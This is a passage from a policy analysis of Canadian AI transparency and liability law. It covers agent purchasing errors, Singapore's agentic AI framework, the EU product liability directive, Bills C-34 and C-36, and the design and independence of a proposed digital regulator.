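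Canada has no law specifically about AI agents, so the customer would rely on ordinary consumer, contract and negligence law. Her easiest remedy is to return the 11 packs she didn't want. The legal question arises if the shop refuses the return or charges her for shipping.

She probably could not cancel the order merely because software placed it. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, for example, recognises contracts that software makes without a person reviewing them. The Act releases people from some contracts made by mistake, but that rule is meant for someone who, for instance, types the wrong number while dealing with a shop's software and gets no chance to correct it, whereas here the customer's own software made the mistake.

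She might have a better claim against the company that runs the agent. ISED explains that consumer protection law requires products to be reasonably safe and to perform as advertised. Her case would be stronger if the company had promised that the agent "reorders exactly what you need", and weaker if it had clearly warned users to check quantities. Some businesses say users are responsible when an agent does not follow their directions, but a contract term to that effect may not always hold. Under Quebec's consumer law, for example, merchants cannot contract out of the consequences of their own acts.

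Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that negligence and product liability may apply when AI causes harm through design flaws, operational failures or foreseeable misuse. In negligence, the customer would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable loss. Confusing 12 packs with a pack of 12 is easy to foresee, and the software could have caught the mistake by comparing the order with last month's. But Canadian courts are cautious about awarding damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so she would probably have to show that the company had undertaken to do her shopping with care and that she had reasonably relied on that undertaking.

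The ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot's wrong answer is only a partial guide, because that chatbot acted for the airline, not the passenger. The ruling is more relevant when the seller supplies the agent, as Amazon does with Alexa. That company then runs the agent, sells the goods and holds most of the records.

Few people would sue over $275, but if the same fault affected 100,000 customers, they would lose $27.5 million in total, and a class action could become worthwhile. The model version would then be one of the most important records, because it could link thousands of odd orders to a single update.

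### Singapore's framework and the EU's liability directive

Singapore has concentrated on preventing such mistakes. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, presents the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The guidance applies whether they built the agent or bought it.

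Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps. A company should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to act responsibly. For a shopping agent, this could mean a spending cap, a person's approval for unusual orders, tests with ambiguous quantities, and a plain explanation of what the agent may buy. The cap, the approval or the tests might each have stopped the order for 144 rolls. But the framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore its advice.

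The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) strengthens people's right to compensation by treating software as a product and making its manufacturer liable for certain damage caused by defects. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Courts have therefore not yet applied it to agents.

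The directive's presumption of defect is narrower than ISED's discussion paper suggests. The paper describes the directive as presuming a product defective unless its provider produces evidence to the contrary, but claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court presumes a defect in some cases, such as when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

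The directive would not entitle the customer to compensation for the paper towels. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally, but not overspending alone. If the agent had deleted her family photographs while tidying her laptop, she might have a claim. A photographer who lost a client's wedding pictures in the same way would have no claim under the directive, though national contract law might help.

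The directive affects record-keeping indirectly. A court can order a company to disclose evidence it has, but the directive does not require the company to create a log. Avoiding records that could be used against it would still be risky for a company, because it would have no evidence to rebut a presumption. The directive also stops companies from using a contract to exclude their liability, so a term making users responsible for every mistake would not protect a company where the damage is of a kind the directive covers.

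Canada could borrow from both. Singapore's steps are cheap to adopt and deal with small financial mistakes, and the EU's rules on evidence would help people who suffer serious harm and cannot examine how the product works.

### Whether it is too early for rules

The strongest practical reason to act soon is that nobody can recreate a missing log. If companies wait for a perfect standard, people who lose money in the meantime will lack evidence when they dispute what an agent did. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

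The case for waiting is that agents and the standards for them are changing quickly. A law that prescribed today's OpenTelemetry fields could make companies maintain an obsolete format. Requiring a particular credential might favour the large developers that already have one. Waiting would also let Canada see how courts apply the EU directive.

These objections are mostly about technical formats. They are much weaker against a requirement to keep a record of basic facts, because customers will need to know what an agent bought and who instructed it, whichever standard is adopted.

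The Canadian Bar Association's proposals largely concern such basic duties. According to CBA National, the association wants a clear division of responsibility between deployers and platforms, set periods for keeping records, and a requirement that businesses carry out due diligence. It is particularly concerned that agents may need more personal information than someone would willingly disclose in a single interaction.

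In Ontario, people usually have two years after discovering a loss to start a lawsuit, so a log of an agent's actions that is deleted after 30 days would often be useless. But two years would be too long to keep every email the agent read. A company could keep the instruction, permissions, action and result for the full two years, and delete unrelated material within weeks unless the customer reported a problem.

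Responsibility is also hard to divide when a business customises another company's agent. Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's agent builder as an example. HubSpot cannot foresee every way a business will use its agents, and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour. The supplier could be responsible for recording what happened, and the business for the limits and instructions it set.

A log would give the customer with 144 rolls evidence. OpenMedia wants a right of appeal to a human, which would let her have a person review that evidence, when otherwise it might go to another chatbot.

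None of the three parts of Geist's proposed Act is specific to agents, but its requirement to publish safety policies could cover them if those policies had to include the rules on when an agent must stop and ask the user. People could then compare agents before giving one their credit card, and the law would not have to set a technical standard.

A narrow duty to record purchases, payments and messages sent to other people is therefore easier to justify than compulsory credentials or a complete chain of custody. It would cover the actions most likely to cost somebody money, and companies could choose the format of the records. The duty should fall mainly on the company that runs the agent's software. A bakery that uses a ready-made agent to reorder flour could not design a log, but it could set a spending limit and keep the receipts it already needs for its accounts.

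## Whether Canada needs a new law, and who would enforce it

The table tests whether existing practice and law are enough in ISED's five areas by comparing what companies do voluntarily, what Canadian law already requires and what the pending bills would add.

| Area | Voluntary practice | Law in force | Law proposed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Hidden marks, file records and some platform labels | Bans on certain sexual and election deepfakes | C-34: labels on regulated social media | No duty on the companies whose systems generate the content |
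| AI interaction | Many chatbots identify themselves, some vaguely | Ontario's hiring notices; Quebec's notices of fully automated decisions | C-34: rules for chatbots that can simulate a relationship; C-36: explanations on request | Customer service chatbots; decisions that people don't know involved AI |
| Information about systems | Model cards and system cards | No general duty | C-34: safety plans for regulated services | Error rates, limitations and training data |
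| Incidents | Some company disclosures; public databases | Reporting rules for particular sectors and for privacy breaches | C-8: cyber incidents at designated companies | Serious harm involving general-purpose systems |
| Agents | Activity logs; early work on credentials | General consumer, contract and negligence law | Nothing specific to agents | No duty to keep a record of what an agent did |

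Not every gap requires a new law. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake under ordinary negligence law, and a shopper can usually return paper towels. These remedies work reasonably well when people can see the mistake and know which company to blame. They are much weaker for hiring software, training data and unreported incidents, where the claim that existing law is enough is least convincing because outsiders may never find out that something went wrong.

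### The voluntary code's record

Canada's 2023 code for advanced generative AI is the best test of whether voluntary promises can fill these gaps. ISED intended companies to follow it until AIDA took effect. ISED's consultation on the code drew feedback from 92 groups and individuals, according to its summary, *What We Heard*. Some doubted that companies would follow a voluntary code at all.

On paper, the code's recommendations on detection tools, chatbot notices, system limitations and incident records cover every area of the 2026 consultation except agents. The code also recommends that developers describe the types of training data they used.

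Early signatories included BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus, and more than 40 organisations had joined by March 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose products Canadians use heavily, were not among the first to sign. Neither were Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, which had taken part in the 2023 consultation.

There is very little evidence on whether signatories comply with the code. It does not require them to report on what they have done, and ISED's discussion paper cites no audit of it. Signatories may be keeping their promises, but customers cannot easily check. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks three years after the code, largely because of European law, which suggests that a recommendation has limited force.

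ISED could improve the code cheaply by asking each signatory for a yearly public statement with links to its documents, and by removing companies that didn't provide one. This would show which signatories were complying but would not affect companies that hadn't signed.

### Procurement, standards and certification

The federal government can set rules for its own use of AI without a new statute. A Treasury Board directive already requires departments to assess their automated decision systems, publish the results and tell people when such a system will help decide their case. The government could also refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier published the chatbot's error rates. Banks and shops that bought the same product could then read those figures too. The requirement would not affect companies that sold nothing to the government.

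Standards would give buyers a common way to compare products. The Standards Council of Canada accredits the organisations that certify compliance with AI standards, and ISED says the government is renewing funding for the council's AI programme. A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can meet it and still sell a chatbot that invents court cases.

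The planned Trusted AI Certification would be more useful to the public if it tested products and published the results. The government could then require it in its own contracts, and a company that falsely claimed to be certified could face action for misleading advertising. Certification would work best for businesses choosing a supplier, since they can insist on it. It would help job applicants less, because they can't choose which hiring software an employer uses.

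### Why C-36 might not help until 2030

C-36 would give people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and to seek human review of those with serious effects, according to Geist's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026). The human review is close to the appeal OpenMedia wants. Geist objects that people may have to wait until 2030 to use these rights.

The delay comes from how the government linked its two bills. Geist explains in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays* (2026) that the part of C-36 giving the new regulator its privacy role cannot take effect until C-34 becomes law and cabinet establishes the regulator, and the rest of C-36 has to wait for that part. This removes much of the advantage of having separate bills, because a dispute about children's social media accounts could still delay privacy reform.

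The table applies Geist's estimates from June 2026, when the government introduced both bills.

| Stage | Estimated time | Approximate end date |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the bills | One year | Mid-2027 |
| Cabinet establishes the Commission and appoints its members; it hires staff and adopts rules | 18 months | End of 2028 |
| The Commission acquires privacy expertise and takes over enforcement | At least two years | End of 2030 or later |
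| Cabinet and the Commission write the remaining regulations | No estimate | After the law takes effect |

The government has given an estimate only for the second stage. Officials said setting up the Commission could take up to 18 months after royal assent, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. The current law and the Privacy Commissioner would stay in place during a phased transition. The final two years of the timeline are Geist's own estimate, and without them the new law could start around the end of 2028.

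It could even start sooner. Cabinet can establish the Commission in law before it has any staff, then bring the privacy law into force by further orders. Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026) reported that the government could put provisions into force before the regulator was fully operating. Companies would then have to explain their decisions, but a rejected borrower whose bank refused to do so might find nobody ready to investigate.

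Some of the bill's provisions do not need later regulations. Geist's examples of rights that do need them include moving personal data between companies, but not explanations of automated decisions. Fasken (2026) likewise lists data mobility, cross-border transfers and certification among the matters left to regulation.

There are still reasons to expect delay. The Canadian Press reported in June that C-36's rules on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices, would probably not take effect before 2028 (Karadeglija, *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026). Officials told a senator that the first regulations under C-22, the bill on police access to data, would probably take 18 months to two years after royal assent, and the rest probably five years (Geist, *Years of Uncertainty*, 2026). C-22 is only a rough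 comparison because its technical requirements are much more complicated.

On this evidence, 2030 is a reasonable forecast, but people could have the new rights in 2028 or 2029 if both bills pass in 2027 and cabinet treats privacy as a priority. Geist thinks a separate privacy bill, enforced by the existing Commissioner, could have been in operation within about a year.

### The proposed regulator

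C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, and C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Cabinet would appoint all five members, as Geist explains in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator* (2026). One of them would become the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner and lead a privacy division with at least one other member. The existing Privacy Commissioner would oversee only the federal government's handling of personal information.

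Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) lists the Commission's main powers under C-34. The Commission could make regulations, review companies' safety plans, and order platforms to block certain content or give accredited researchers access to data. It would also receive complaints. Before making a formal complaint about harmful content, a person would have to make best efforts to resolve it with the platform, according to privacylawyer.ca (2026).

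The Commission could issue binding orders for breaches of the privacy law and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum fine for certain offences would be $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Gowling WLG. The current Privacy Commissioner cannot issue binding orders or impose penalties like these on businesses.

A company that disputed a privacy penalty would first have to ask the Commission that imposed it for a review. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that C-36 leaves out the tribunal proposed in C-27. The commissioner who set the penalty could not take part in the review, but Geist points out that other members of the same division could. The company could then appeal to the Federal Court, which would generally defer to the Commission on the facts and the size of the penalty.

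### OpenMedia's objection and Solomon's answer

OpenMedia argues that the regulator would have a serious conflict of interest because it would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI. It wants the independent Privacy Commissioner to keep enforcing privacy rights in matters involving AI.

Critics made a similar objection to AIDA, but AIDA's commissioner would have worked inside ISED, whereas C-34 would create a separate Commission. The new bills also come from two ministers, with the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture sponsoring C-34 (House of Commons of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026) and Solomon sponsoring C-36. OpenMedia's description of a regulator inside a single ministry is therefore too simple.

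The concern about independence is still reasonable, because a cabinet with a target for AI adoption would choose the people who decide whether to penalise AI companies. By contrast, both houses of Parliament must approve the Privacy Commissioner's appointment, and the Commissioner reports to them directly.

OpenMedia's executive director, Matt Hatfield, told the heritage committee in November that the Commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, according to Schuler (2026), in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. He proposed that MPs from all parties vet the nominees, that a parliamentary committee review the most important regulations, and that the Commission need a full quorum before it could act. As the bill stands, the chairperson could run the Commission alone at first.

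Solomon's main defence of the Commission is that it would be powerful. In September, he promised "a regulator with teeth" that could do more than "name and shame", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). He also spoke of "billions of dollars in fines". A penalty of 3% of revenue could reach $1 billion only for a company with revenue above about $33 billion, so his figure applies to a few of the largest companies.

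Solomon's argument justifies stronger powers, but it doesn't answer OpenMedia, because Parliament could give those powers to the Privacy Commissioner instead of a new body. C-27 would have kept that office in charge of business privacy and let it issue binding orders.

The Commissioner's recent record supports both sides. In May 2026, the federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts said their investigation had led OpenAI to protect Canadians' personal information better (Burns, 2026, *ChatGPT investigation highlights the need to modernize Canada’s privacy laws, regulators say*). The existing office can therefore influence a large AI company, but the regulators also asked for more modern laws.

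A better argument for the new Commission is that privacy and safety overlap. A rule requiring chatbot companies to watch for users planning violence would also affect everyone else's privacy, and one regulator could weigh both. But two regulators can also do this by coordinating, as Geist notes they do in the United Kingdom and Australia. He knows of no peer democracy that combines the two jobs in one regulator.

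He also asks whether the change could endanger the European Union's finding that Canadian law adequately protects personal data. That finding makes it easier for European companies to send data to Canadian businesses. The EU expects an independent data protection authority, but its rules allow governments to appoint the members of such authorities, so cabinet appointments alone would probably not lead it to withdraw the finding. Government influence over the Commission's privacy decisions would be a greater risk.

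### What C-34 leaves for later

In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist told the heritage committee that C-34 leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. They include which platforms the bill covers. The criteria for labelling synthetic content would also be set later, so MPs are voting on a labelling duty without knowing how much content it would cover.

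The government has defended leaving the details to the regulator. When asked during the October debate what standards a platform would have to meet to be exempt from the ban on accounts for under-16s, Marc Miller, the minister responsible for C-34, replied that Canada needed a regulator that could write "precisely these guidelines" (Geist, *Regulator First, Rules Later*, 2026). Another MP said that settling every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, a claim Geist called implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs asked for more clarity about the regulator, and the Conservative critic, Rachael Thomas, questioned the scope of its authority (Collins, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, 2026).

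It makes sense to leave some decisions to regulation, because watermarks changed considerably between July and October 2026 and Parliament could not amend a statute that quickly. Geist prefers disclosure rules partly because they avoid locking in requirements that soon go out of date, so he can't consistently object to all such delegation.

The bill should include the basic duty, but the technical format of a label can be decided later. If C-34 required platforms to preserve marks, for example, the Commission could decide which formats count. The risk tiers that ICLMG proposed would strike a similar balance by guaranteeing a minimum level of regulation in the statute.

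### Federal and provincial powers

Parliament cannot regulate every use of AI. It has power over criminal law and over trade that affects the whole country, while the provinces regulate most contracts, consumer sales and workplaces. In 2011, the Supreme Court of Canada advised that a proposed federal securities law exceeded Parliament's powers because it would have regulated the industry's day-to-day business.

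Requiring developers to document general-purpose models would be fairly easy to defend, because they sell the same model across Canada and no province could manage the issue alone. Requiring every employer that uses hiring software to give notice would be harder to defend, because most employment falls under provincial law. C-36 avoids part of this problem by covering personal information that organisations handle in commercial activities, as Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains, but that limit could also exclude many job applicants.

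The federal government also has little power to regulate provincial public services. ISED notes that an Ontario law requires accountability frameworks for AI in the province's public sector. If an Ontario agency used AI to assess an application for benefits, Ontario would normally decide what to tell the applicant.

Federal privacy law already reduces duplication by letting Cabinet exempt businesses for activities within a province that has a substantially similar law, as it has done for Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. A federal transparency law could do the same, so a Montreal lender would not have to send a customer two notices about one decision. The provinces and Ottawa can also investigate together, as they did with OpenAI, though Geist questions how provincial commissioners would work with the new Commission.

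### Small firms, Europe and US trade pressure

Small firms raised practical objections even to the voluntary code. In 2023, some respondents said small businesses would struggle with measures such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. According to ISED, they also feared that investors would avoid Canada if the code seemed impractical. These concerns are another reason to keep the heaviest duties on developers.

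Using European definitions and documents would reduce compliance costs for companies that already sell in Europe. It would not replace a Canadian legal duty, because European regulators have no reason to enforce their rules for users in Canada.

The United States could respond to any binding rule with trade pressure. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. A notice on a chatbot would cost those companies far less than the tax, and California has several similar rules. But the Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, so following California might not protect Canada from complaints.

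A transparency law would be easier to defend if it treated Canadian and foreign companies alike and asked for summaries instead of source code. The North American trade agreement that took effect in 2020 restricts demands for source code but allows regulators to obtain it for a specific investigation. According to Geist, some companies have warned that they may leave Canada if C-22 passes in its current form. They would have much less reason to leave over a requirement to provide documents they already publish elsewhere.

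### Three routes compared

The government could introduce a separate transparency act, amend the two bills or rely on standards and guidance.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transparency act | Slow to draft and pass, but could start soon afterwards under an existing regulator | All five areas, within federal powers | Strong if it names a regulator and sets penalties |
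| Amendments to C-34 and C-36 | Quickest to become law; enforcement waits for the new Commission | Mainly social media, some chatbots and personal information | Strong once the Commission is working |
| Standards and guidance | Months for guidance, often years for a new standard | Companies that sign up, seek certification or sell to the government | Weak, except through contracts and existing law |

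A member of the government's AI task force supports amending the bills. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Strategy Task Force Final Report* argued that Canada could carry out most of the report's proposed safeguards through online harms and privacy laws that covered AI. This would avoid a third set of definitions but concentrate even more work in the new Commission.

Parliamentary procedure limits this route too. Once the House has approved a bill in principle at second reading, a committee normally cannot add amendments that go beyond the bill's scope. The heritage committee could probably amend C-34 to require social media services to preserve watermarks, but a duty to publish training data would be much harder to fit in. C-36 had not reached committee as of July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).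 That bill deals with personal information, so it is poorly suited to rules on deepfakes or purchases by AI agents.

Guidance could help fastest with a case like Quinn, because the Competition Act already prohibits materially misleading claims to customers. The Competition Bureau could explain when it would consider a chatbot with a human name misleading, and the Act's large penalties would give businesses a reason to listen. However, courts might interpret the Act more narrowly than the Bureau did, and guidance cannot create a new duty to report incidents or keep an agent's records.

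Those duties need legislation, and a separate act is the most natural place for them. AIDA's failure shows the danger of waiting for a comprehensive AI law, and a transparency act could be much shorter. It could require large developers to publish their safety policies and a summary of each system, report serious incidents, and keep basic records of their agents' purchases and messages. The same act could require Geist's proposed reports on government demands.

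Such an act would need an enforcer from the day it took effect. Shen and colleagues criticised California's training data law partly because it named no agency to enforce it. The new Commission would be an obvious choice, but then the act would have to wait for it too. In the meantime, the Competition Bureau could check for missing or false disclosures, and the Privacy Commissioner could handle disclosures about personal information. Neither is well suited to receiving reports of serious AI incidents, so Parliament would have to give that work to another body with the technical staff to understand the reports and the independence to publish what it learned.
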